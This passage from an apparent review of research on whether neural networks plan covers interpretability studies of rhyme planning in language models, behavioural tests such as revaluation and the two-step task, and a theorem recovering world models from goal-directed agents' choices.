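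How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models generating strings from an artificial grammar computed little about tokens beyond the next few. In path-finding tasks, where an early step can rule out the goal, the computation before each output contained much more information about distant tokens. Researchers looking for planning in ordinary language models therefore need a task in which a later word constrains the earlier ones.

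### The rhyming experiment

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised most of the line and then looked for a rhyme, or chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it.

The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, as others later did for the chess network BT4. Features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that inserting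 a chosen word succeeded in 70% of cases across 25 poems. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions in the text.

The changes in the middle of the line are the best evidence of planning. If the model selected a rhyme only at the end of the line, removing "rabbit" should not also have removed "like a starving". The word "like" sets up a comparison with an animal, and the experiments indicate that the "rabbit" features helped produce that word.

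The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they gave few examples of these features affecting the middle of the line. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on the same model, because its weights are private. In 2026, several groups looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### Choosing a word to suit a later one

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the later one. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If that representation causes it to write "Austin" two words later, the model meets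 the first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because it would have written "is" anyway.

Researchers tested open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on short sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so choosing correctly between "a" and "an" requires some information about the next word. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

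In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article "a" or "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is more common and the models choose it by default.

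A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing these features while holding all the others fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planned word must act largely through other features that select the article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but a similar explanation is less plausible for another of their tasks. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the larger models used the coming number, 1, to choose "is" over "are". Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

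These results meet both conditions, but the planned word is only two places away. A rhyme requires a longer plan.

### Do open models write towards a rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The rhyme seemed to have little effect on most of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

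At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed. To test whether these words led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered versions of the line and had the models fill it in, with the intervention still active. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often in both versions. The altered words were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original ones, so there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

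Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 families. Instead of isolating features, they averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme and at the end of lines with another, and added a multiple of the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

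Adding this vector at a single token changed the rhyme in all the models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one normally did. The middle of the line could change too. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second. If a model then filled the gap with the planned rhyme more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have pointed towards it. All 23 models did this. In all of them, steering the model towards a particular answer to a question also changed its choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues concluded that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan implicitly.

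The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they set different standards. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line contains any hint of its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether, in a model already pushed towards a new rhyme, a line written for that rhyme makes it more likely than the original line does. A slight hint could pass the first test and fail the second. The first test may also count some things that aren't planning. Lines that end in "-ight" are often about night and light, so an average over them may capture a topic as well as a sound. A line about moonlight would make "night" more likely even if the model had planned nothing.

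Both studies found stronger effects in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that their larger models seemed to use to plan short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model started writing "in the night".

They suggest that the usual training method does little to encourage further planning. A model in training predicts each word of a text that someone else has written. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" easily. In Sokoban, an agent's bad move affected the rest of its game. When language models learn by reinforcement on their own output, their earlier words similarly affect what follows, so this training may encourage more planning.

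### Storing a rhyme without using it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where models keep information about a coming rhyme and whether they use it. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could predict the rhyming word from a model's activity at the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

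The researchers then took pairs of runs whose first lines had different rhymes and copied activity from one run to the other, either at the line break or at the last word before it. The figures below show how often the second line took on the other run's rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
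| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other large models, a probe could read the rhyme there, but changing that information had almost no effect on the output. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice the size of the Gemma model. In the Gemma model, five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Copying only what these heads pass on changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing all the activity in the best single layer changed it 63% of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of first lines.

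Success at the last word is much weaker evidence of planning. That word is part of the prompt, so replacing its activity is similar to giving the model a different first line. This would affect any model that rhymes, even one that retrieves the sound only when it writes the rhyming word. But a model that doesn't use the line break might still plan, because it could store candidate rhymes at the last word. Ma and Rui measured only how the second line ended, so their results don't show whether the upcoming rhyme affected the earlier words in that line.

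Other studies found that few models use the line break. Maar and colleagues could effectively change the rhyme from there only in Gemma-3 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Jacopin at first reported reproducing Anthropic's result in two smaller models, Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), but later corrected this because interventions at the line break had no effect. In his main example, the probability of an inserted word rose from almost zero to 46%, but only when he intervened at the last token before the rhyme. Intervening that late can change the model's choice of rhyme, but it can't show that the model chose a rhyme in advance.

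### Agents that represent the better action and take the worse one

The gap between storing information and using it also appears when language models act as agents. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to cross a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares, and to shop on a simulated website. The models often moved back and forth between the same places, even when they had seen enough to do better.

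The researchers trained probes to identify the best action. In the grid, this was the move that left the shortest path to the goal on the map the agent had seen so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times and averaging its final rewards. They compared the probe's choice with the model's in each situation. In the grid, only the probe was right in 34% to 58% of cases, and only the model was right in less than 2%. In the shop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of cases, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%.

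The probes may have computed the best moves, because the agents' activity also contained an accurate map of the grid. This is less likely given that the grid probes still did well when the best move was a detour around a known obstacle rather than a step towards the goal. But even if the values were present, the models may not have used them, because changing the activity along the probe's direction had only small and inconsistent effects on behaviour.

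Luo and colleagues had more success with a different intervention. They measured how a model's activity normally changes when one action becomes better than another, then added that change in favour of the action the probe rated best. The smallest model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and the largest model's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. These gains show that the models could make better decisions, but not that they had computed the values on their own, because the probes supplied guidance learned from correct examples. In the grid, the program also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move the probe rated best, which may account for part of the improvement.

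The chess network's forgotten puzzles showed a similar gap, but in that case the researchers had stronger evidence that the network used a future move in its calculation. The evidence that these agents represent which action is better is stronger than the evidence that they plan.

### Turning written reasoning into direct answers

Written reasoning can be amortised in the same way as search. A model first solves many problems with a chain of thought. Engineers then discard the working and train a model to give the final answers directly. For 47 × 36, the working might include 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, but the training example would contain only the question and 1,692. AlphaZero's network is similarly trained on the visit counts from a search, without the individual search steps.

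How much accuracy a model loses by answering directly depends on what its written reasoning contributed. If the reasoning only justified an answer the model had already computed, a direct answer should be just as accurate. If each step needed the result of the previous one, accuracy may fall, unless the model learns a shorter method that fits into a single forward pass. A 50-layer model that writes 20 tokens of reasoning can feed results back in at the first layer, so they can pass through up to 1,050 layers in sequence before the model finishes computing the next token.

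If a model is less accurate without written reasoning, that doesn't show how the writing helped. The text records intermediate results, but it also gives the model more forward passes. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens, which add passes but record nothing. In experiments on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that models use pre-caching to compute during filler tokens, much as the Sokoban agent gained time by pacing. But filler can't carry a result back to the first layer, so it lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them.

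A distilled model may also perform poorly on problems larger than those it trained on because, unlike a model that writes out its reasoning, it can't add steps for a longer multiplication.

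## Can behaviour alone distinguish planning from a stored policy?

The best evidence of planning so far has come from researchers who could read and change a network's activity. Often an observer can't do this, because a company keeps the weights private or the agent is an animal or a person. The observer then has only a record of situations and choices, and a lookup table can reproduce any finite record without planning.

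Suppose someone watches an agent make 1,000 choices. A table with 1,000 rows, each pairing everything the agent had observed up to that point with its next action, would make the same choices. If they watched for longer, a longer table would still match. Knowing what the agent would have done in other situations doesn't help in principle either, because a large enough table could cover those too, as long as the test has a time limit and the agent can distinguish only a finite number of inputs.

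### A machine that converses by lookup

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a thought experiment based on such a table. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge replies C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

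The machine gives sensible replies for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, Block's conclusion is easier to accept for planning. "Planning" names a way of producing an action, so two agents that always act alike can differ in whether they plan.

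Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. There are then 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also described a smaller machine that stores just one reply to each remark, but if the judge makes fifty of the hundred remarks, it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

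He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He also considered a revised definition that counts a system as intelligent only if it avoids an exponentially growing search. In his view, anyone who adopts this definition accepts his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

That is a fair defence of a claim about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who suspects a real agent of using a table. Real agents have limited storage, so an agent that succeeds in far more unrelated situations than it could store must be doing more than retrieving answers. Ginsberg applied the same counting argument to universal plans. The situations must be unrelated because otherwise an agent could store a few answers and copy the nearest one.

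Success on this scale doesn't show that the agent plans, because learned heuristics also cover vast numbers of cases. In the L/R problem with varying payments, L pays a, and R pays b and then offers a choice between c and d. If each payment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an agent that ignores the payments and always chooses R is right in 11 cases out of 12, or 92% of the time. The rule "head for the largest single payment" looks more sensible but is right only 83% of the time. A high score on random cases is therefore poor evidence of planning, and an observer learns more from a few cases chosen so that a planner and a plausible rule would act differently.

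### Changing a payoff

A revaluation test changes something that affects a decision and checks whether the agent changes its choice before any new practice. In the original L/R problem, suppose an experimenter cuts the payoff for "up" at B from 6 to 0 and tells the agent while it is at S. L is still worth 3, but R is now worth 1, so a planner switches to L at once. An agent following a stored policy keeps choosing R until it is retrained.

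The experimenter has to check before the agent practises, because relearning can be quick. Suppose a Q-learning agent has settled on estimates of 7 for R, 6 for up and 3 for L, and moves each estimate halfway towards its new target. If it discovers the cut only by experience, its estimate for R is still 7 after the first attempt, because the lower payoff has changed only the estimate at B. Over the next three attempts, the estimate for R falls to 5.5, 4 and then 2.875. This is below the estimate for L, so the agent chooses L on the fifth attempt. An observer who saw only that attempt might think the agent had planned.

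*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version of this test that psychologists use on animals. An animal learns to press two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenters then make one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and let the animal press the levers without delivering any pellets. If the animal knows which lever leads to which flavour, it should avoid the lever for the unattractive one. If it has stored only how rewarding each lever used to be, it should treat the two alike. The test uses two levers because illness might make the animal press less in general.

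Animals usually pass this test at first, but after extensive training they can fail it under some conditions. The same behaviour may therefore begin as planning and later become a stored habit.

People can be told about the change. In the "slips of action" task, described in the review *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (2025), participants learn which response earns points for each of several pictures. The experimenters then cross out some of the outcomes and explain that these now lose points. Participants who still make the responses that earn those outcomes are acting from habit, despite knowing about the change.

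An agent can also pass a revaluation test without planning. The agent is told about the change through its input, and a policy trained with payoffs as inputs can respond to a new payoff without search. In the example above, once the 6 becomes 0, the largest payment left is the 3 for L, so the largest-payment rule switches to L, as a planner would. Cutting the 6 to 2.5 would be a better test. R would then be worth 3.5, so a planner would stay with R, but the rule would switch to L.

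Akam and colleagues also mention an intermediate method, the successor representation. An agent using it stores which states each action usually leads to, and multiplies these predictions by the current payoffs. At S, it would have stored that R leads to B and then to the payoff for "up". If it learns that this payoff is now 0, it can work out that R is worth 1 without simulating the two steps. But if someone swaps the exits, so that L leads to B, its predictions are out of date.

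Swapping the exits is therefore a harder test than changing a payoff. The agent fails if it has stored where its actions lead, or if its inputs include the payoffs but not the layout. But if training included many layouts and described each one in the input, the agent could have learned a rule for those too. To interpret a success, the observer needs to know what varied during training.

Failure to adapt to a change is also ambiguous, because the agent may still be planning. A planner with an outdated model can keep to its old route, as the Dyna agents did in the maze. An agent may also work out the effect of a change without acting on it, since the chess network sometimes looked ahead to a winning line and then played another move.

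### The two-step task

A single revaluation gives an experimenter only one or two informative choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests people repeatedly. Each trial has two steps. The participant first chooses between two options, X and Y. X leads to a green state 70% of the time and a blue state 30% of the time, and Y does the reverse. In either state, the participant chooses between two further options, each of which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

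The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant thinks both states are equally good, with a 0.5 chance of reward. She chooses X, lands in the blue state against the odds and wins. A simple model-free learner credits X with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner raises its estimate for the blue state, say to 0.6, and works out the value of each option:

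X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Y: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner should therefore switch to Y, because Y is the better way to reach the blue state. If the participant had lost in the blue state, a planner would have had more reason to stay with X. Each strategy thus predicts its own pattern:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat the choice | repeat the choice |
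| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat the choice | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat the choice |

Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials, and as a group they showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, but how much more depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that combines the two strategies' values for each option:

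Q = w × Q(planning) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The median weight w on planning was 39%, but varied between people. Later studies have also found mixtures, including *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), which tested people with alcohol use disorder.

A low weight on planning doesn't show that someone can't plan, because participants in this task have little reason to make the effort. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports simulations in which planning earned no more reward than model-free learning. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

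### Simple rules that look like planning

To make planning worthwhile, Akam and colleagues raised the probability of common transitions to 80% and removed the choice at the second step. One state gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. In this version, a planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and a model-free learner on 59.4%. Other researchers have also made the transitions more predictable. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), participants choose spaceships that reach their usual planets 80% of the time.

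In the simplified task, however, the model-free learner also appeared to plan. It was more likely to switch after a reward that followed a rare transition than after a reward that followed a common one, even though it ignored transitions. This happened because its preferences tended to be weaker at the start of rewarded trials with rare transitions. Suppose the green state is currently the good one, so X is the right choice. If the learner chooses X, a common transition followed by a reward happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a rare transition followed by a reward 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If it chooses Y, each happens 16% of the time. A reward after a rare transition is therefore much more likely to have come from a wrong choice than a reward after a common one. The learner tends to choose wrongly when it has no strong preference, and it is then also more likely to switch on the next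 trial. When the researchers controlled for whether each choice had been right, the false sign of planning disappeared.

They found two other strategies that this correction couldn't expose. One is a table with four entries:

| Previous trial ended with | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in green | X |
| No reward in green | Y |
| Reward in blue | Y |
| No reward in blue | X |

This table never changes, and using it involves no prediction of where X or Y will lead, yet it fully reproduces the planner's pattern. Within a block of trials, it picks the better option 80% of the time and wins on about 61% of trials, more than the model-free learner does. An observer can still distinguish it from a planner by looking at earlier trials, because the table's choice depends only on the previous trial, while a planner's estimates also reflect the ones before it.

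The other strategy is harder to detect. The agent assumes that the world is in one of two conditions, "green is good" or "blue is good", and updates their probabilities after each result. If the two start out equally likely, one reward in the green state raises the probability of "green is good" to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%, ignoring the small chance that the good state has changed in between. The agent then follows a fixed rule of choosing X if green is probably good and Y if blue is. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way.

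Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by checking which strategy's equations fitted the choices better, but they had simulated 100,000 trials for each agent. People usually complete a few hundred, and they may mix strategies or use one that nobody has thought to test. The researchers therefore suggest that some experiments may need evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

Akam and colleagues doubt that this problem undermines most of the research on people. Participants usually learn the structure of the task from instructions and do only about 200 trials, which leaves little time to discover such rules by experience. Laboratory animals train for much longer, so their apparent planning is more doubtful. They liken the stored rule to a commute. Someone who once compared several routes to work may eventually just check whether it is rush hour and take the route that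 usually works best at that time.

One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that X leads mostly to blue. A reward in the green state then no longer always favours X, and both the four-entry table and the two-condition rule fail. A planner only has to update its model of where X and Y lead. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) uses a version of the task with such reversals and signals each one to the participant. A stored rule with four conditions instead of two could still work, but it would be more complicated and harder to learn.

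### A planning pattern from model-free training

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) showed that a network can acquire the planner's pattern through model-free training alone. They trained a recurrent network on many episodes of a two-step task like the simplified one, giving it its previous action and reward along with its current observation at each step. They then froze its weights and tested it on new episodes.

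With its weights frozen, the network could adjust to recent rewards only through the activity it carried from one step to the next. It still adjusted, and its choices showed the planner's pattern in all eight training runs. The results of several earlier trials affected its choices, as they had in rats that performed the task, so it wasn't just using the four-entry table.

Wang and colleagues describe this as one learning algorithm producing another. The slow, model-free algorithm adjusts the weights, and the network's activity then implements a faster procedure suited to the task.

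That faster procedure may not involve planning. Wang and colleagues describe the task as alternating between two versions, each of which could become familiar. The network may have stored the right response to each version and learned to recognise the current one, which is the two-condition strategy that Akam and colleagues described. Its frozen weights would then define a fixed policy that takes recent history as input, much as the network in the L/R problem takes the four payments. Testing the network with reversed transitions that were absent from its training would help to distinguish this strategy from planning.

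### Time, effort and depth

Response times are not a reliable test for planning. Planning takes time, so a planner might respond more slowly to harder problems, but Block's machine might also slow down, because a longer list takes longer to search. People can hesitate between two options that seem equally good without thinking about what follows from either. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same time over every position, so its response times can't show whether it looks ahead within a forward pass.

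Fast responses are more informative, because they limit how much search was possible. If a program needs a microsecond to evaluate one position and moves after a millisecond, it can't have evaluated more than a thousand positions one after another. That rules out a large search but not a short look-ahead.

A gain from extra computation is better evidence of planning. Looking up the same entry in a table twice gives the same answer, so an agent that improves when it has more time must be doing something else, though it may not be planning. Suppose a rule of thumb gives the right answer 70% of the time, with random, independent errors. An agent that applies it three times and takes the majority answer is right 78% of the time. The Sokoban agent's gains from thinking time became convincing evidence of planning only when probes showed its routes improving during the pauses.

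Experimenters can also limit the computation available for planning by giving people a demanding second task. Akam and colleagues cite studies in which doing such a task during the two-step task disrupted people's apparent planning, but no longer did so after much more training. The trained participants may have replaced planning with a stored rule, although their choices in the two-step task alone might still look like planning.

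Errors that increase with the required depth are also hard to interpret. We would expect almost any imperfect agent to get gradually worse as depth increases. A heuristic that picks the right action 95% of the time at each step gets all the actions right in 77% of five-step problems and 60% of ten-step problems. Longer problems may also be rarer in training. An agent that plans three steps ahead should show a sharper drop, doing well when the decisive payoff is three steps away and badly when it is four. Even that drop isn't conclusive, since the Atari network that copied a planner also inherited the planner's short horizon.

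### Comparing goals with mechanisms

An observer can also ask which kind of explanation predicts an agent's behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds. A "device" explanation states directly which output follows each input. An "agent" explanation states a goal, and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. If both kinds are equally plausible at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

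P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M(device) is the same average over all the input–output rules. Averaging penalises vague explanations because a set of rules flexible enough to fit any path must spread its probability over all possible paths, leaving little for the path the system actually took.

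Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In an agent explanation, the triangle's goal had to be one of the balloons. A device rule could depend only on what was directly in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. These have 24 combinations, which allow about 10¹⁴ rules without random errors. The figures below are the negative logarithms of M(device) and M(agent), so the lower figure marks the better explanation. A difference of 1 means the better explanation is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

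| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path favours it even more, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction to nearby walls would be unlikely to lead there. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation fit this path worse than the device explanation until the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal, after which it fit much better. The conclusion therefore depends on which explanations the observer considers.

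A system can have a high probability of being an "agent" in this sense without doing any planning. The observer predicts the triangle's moves by solving an MDP for each balloon, but the triangle itself solves nothing, since an experimenter can choose its path by hand. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well without tree search. They call the network entirely reactive, but it is much easier to describe it as trying to win at Go than to list its weights. The method can show that a goal summarises behaviour well, but a stored policy for reaching that goal would get the same result as a planner.

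Adding more device rules wouldn't solve this problem. If the rules include every possible computer program, some will contain a planner and a goal. The device explanation can then match any agent explanation by adding a fixed-length description of the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalising programs that take longer to run, but this penalty measures how efficiently an observer could reproduce the behaviour, not how the system produced it.

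### What each test can exclude

In the table below, the observer sees only the agent's behaviour. "Excludes" means the explanation becomes very unlikely, given what the observer knows about the agent's storage, speed and training.

| Result | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success in far more unrelated situations than the agent could store | Stored answers as the only method | Learned heuristics and internal planning |
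| The choice changes as soon as the agent learns of a new payoff | A fixed action or value for each state | A policy with payoffs as inputs, or a successor representation |
| The choice changes as soon as the agent learns that its actions lead elsewhere | Stored predictions of where actions lead | A policy trained on many layouts, with the layout as an input |
| No change after either kind of news | A planner that received the news and acted on it | A planner with an outdated model, or one whose conclusion something else overrode |
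| The planner's pattern in the two-step task, after correcting for right choices | Simple model-free learning of the value of each option | A fixed rule based on recent rewards |
| The same pattern when the transitions also reverse | The four-entry table and the two-condition rule | A more complicated rule learned from many reversals |
| A very fast response | Any search that would take longer | Stored answers, heuristics or a short look-ahead |
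| Better choices with more time | Looking up a finished answer | Repeated use of an unreliable rule, or gradual computation without look-ahead |
| Errors that begin at a particular depth | Reliable planning beyond that depth | A short-sighted planner, a copy of one, or heuristics that fail on long problems |
| A goal predicts behaviour better than simple reactions do | The simple reactions in the comparison | A stored policy that serves the same goal |

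## Can an agent's model of the world be recovered from its choices?

Even if observers can't tell from behaviour how an agent chooses its actions, they may be able to tell what it knows about its world. In the original L/R problem, an observer can't learn from a stored "R" where R leads. But an agent that can pursue many goals makes many choices, which together contain much more information. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine the transition probabilities of its environment, to within a known error. Their result derives a model from a policy and its goals, which is the reverse of using a model and a goal to plan a policy.

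According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" covers video generators and learned simulators as well as models that predict an environment's dynamics. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of s, a and s′. A planner can chain these one-step predictions to simulate any course of action.

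### What the theorem assumes

The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. It is a goal-conditioned policy, though it can also take into account what has happened so far. The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually, and it may also specify the action to take there. Sub-goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the number of sub-goals is the sequence's depth. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by completing a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

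The theorem applies even to imperfect agents. For every goal up to some maximum depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 48% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

### Reading a probability from a choice

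Suppose R leads from S to B with probability 0.7 and to A otherwise, and the agent can always return to S. An observer who doesn't know this probability can find it by offering the agent a choice between two compound goals. Both require the agent to take R from S ten times, returning to S between attempts. One goal is to reach B at most k times, and the other is to reach it more than k times.

The agent must commit itself in advance. If its first action is R, it has chosen "at most k", and if its first action is L, it has chosen "more than k". This first action doesn't count as one of the ten attempts. Since the agent can't influence where R leads, the better choice depends only on the odds:

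| k | Chance of reaching B at most k times | Chance of reaching B more than k times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The observer varies k and looks only at the first action each time. A perfect agent switches to "at most k" at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10 = 0.7. The estimate matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, because the agent would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. For nearly perfect agents and many attempts, Richens and colleagues subtract one half from the switching point before dividing, which would give 0.65 here.

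A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.2, it must still switch at 7. Switching at 6 would mean choosing "at most 6", which succeeds 35% of the time. The other choice succeeds 65% of the time, and the agent must achieve at least 80% of that, or 52%. With δ = 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate could be from 0.6 to 0.8.

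To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. The observer infers the probabilities from the agent's choices alone, without needing to see where the actions lead.

### How accurate is the recovered model?

If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

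Each attempt has two sub-goals: taking R at S and then getting the required outcome. The initial commitment adds one more, so ten attempts have a depth of n = 21. For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error is then at most 0.145. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the error is at most 0.046.

A higher failure rate δ loosens the bound, but a greater depth n can make up for it. At a depth of 201, the bound for an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate is 0.145, the same as for a perfect agent at a depth of 21. When δ is small and n is large, the error is smaller than this bound, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

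The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, an estimate recovered from the choices of a perfect agent at a depth of 21 could be wrong by 0.031, about three times P. Such an agent may therefore be competent without knowing much about unlikely outcomes.

An agent that is competent only at one-step goals need not reveal any of these probabilities. Suppose its goal is to be in B after its next action. If it chooses R, the observer learns only that R is at least as likely as L to lead to B. The probabilities for R and L could be 0.9 and 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01, or equal, so this ranking isn't enough to simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues proved that even the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on any single transition probability. The longer goals work because they make the agent compare an unknown probability with a threshold that the observer controls.

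Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures as the length of one run varies. The agents had learned about the environment from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. For those with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals up to a depth of 10 to 0.034 at a depth of 50, but only to 0.031 at a depth of 600. For those with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because these agents had learned an inaccurate model, which further questions can't correct.

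Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the results. The estimates still improved as the agents' average performance on long goals rose, which suggests that the method can work despite occasional failures. However, every agent planned with an explicit learned model. The method had no access to these models, but the experiment did not test whether the method also works on agents without them.

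A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. It also shows that goals built from only two different sub-goals are enough to recover a model from less general agents.

### Containing a model and using one

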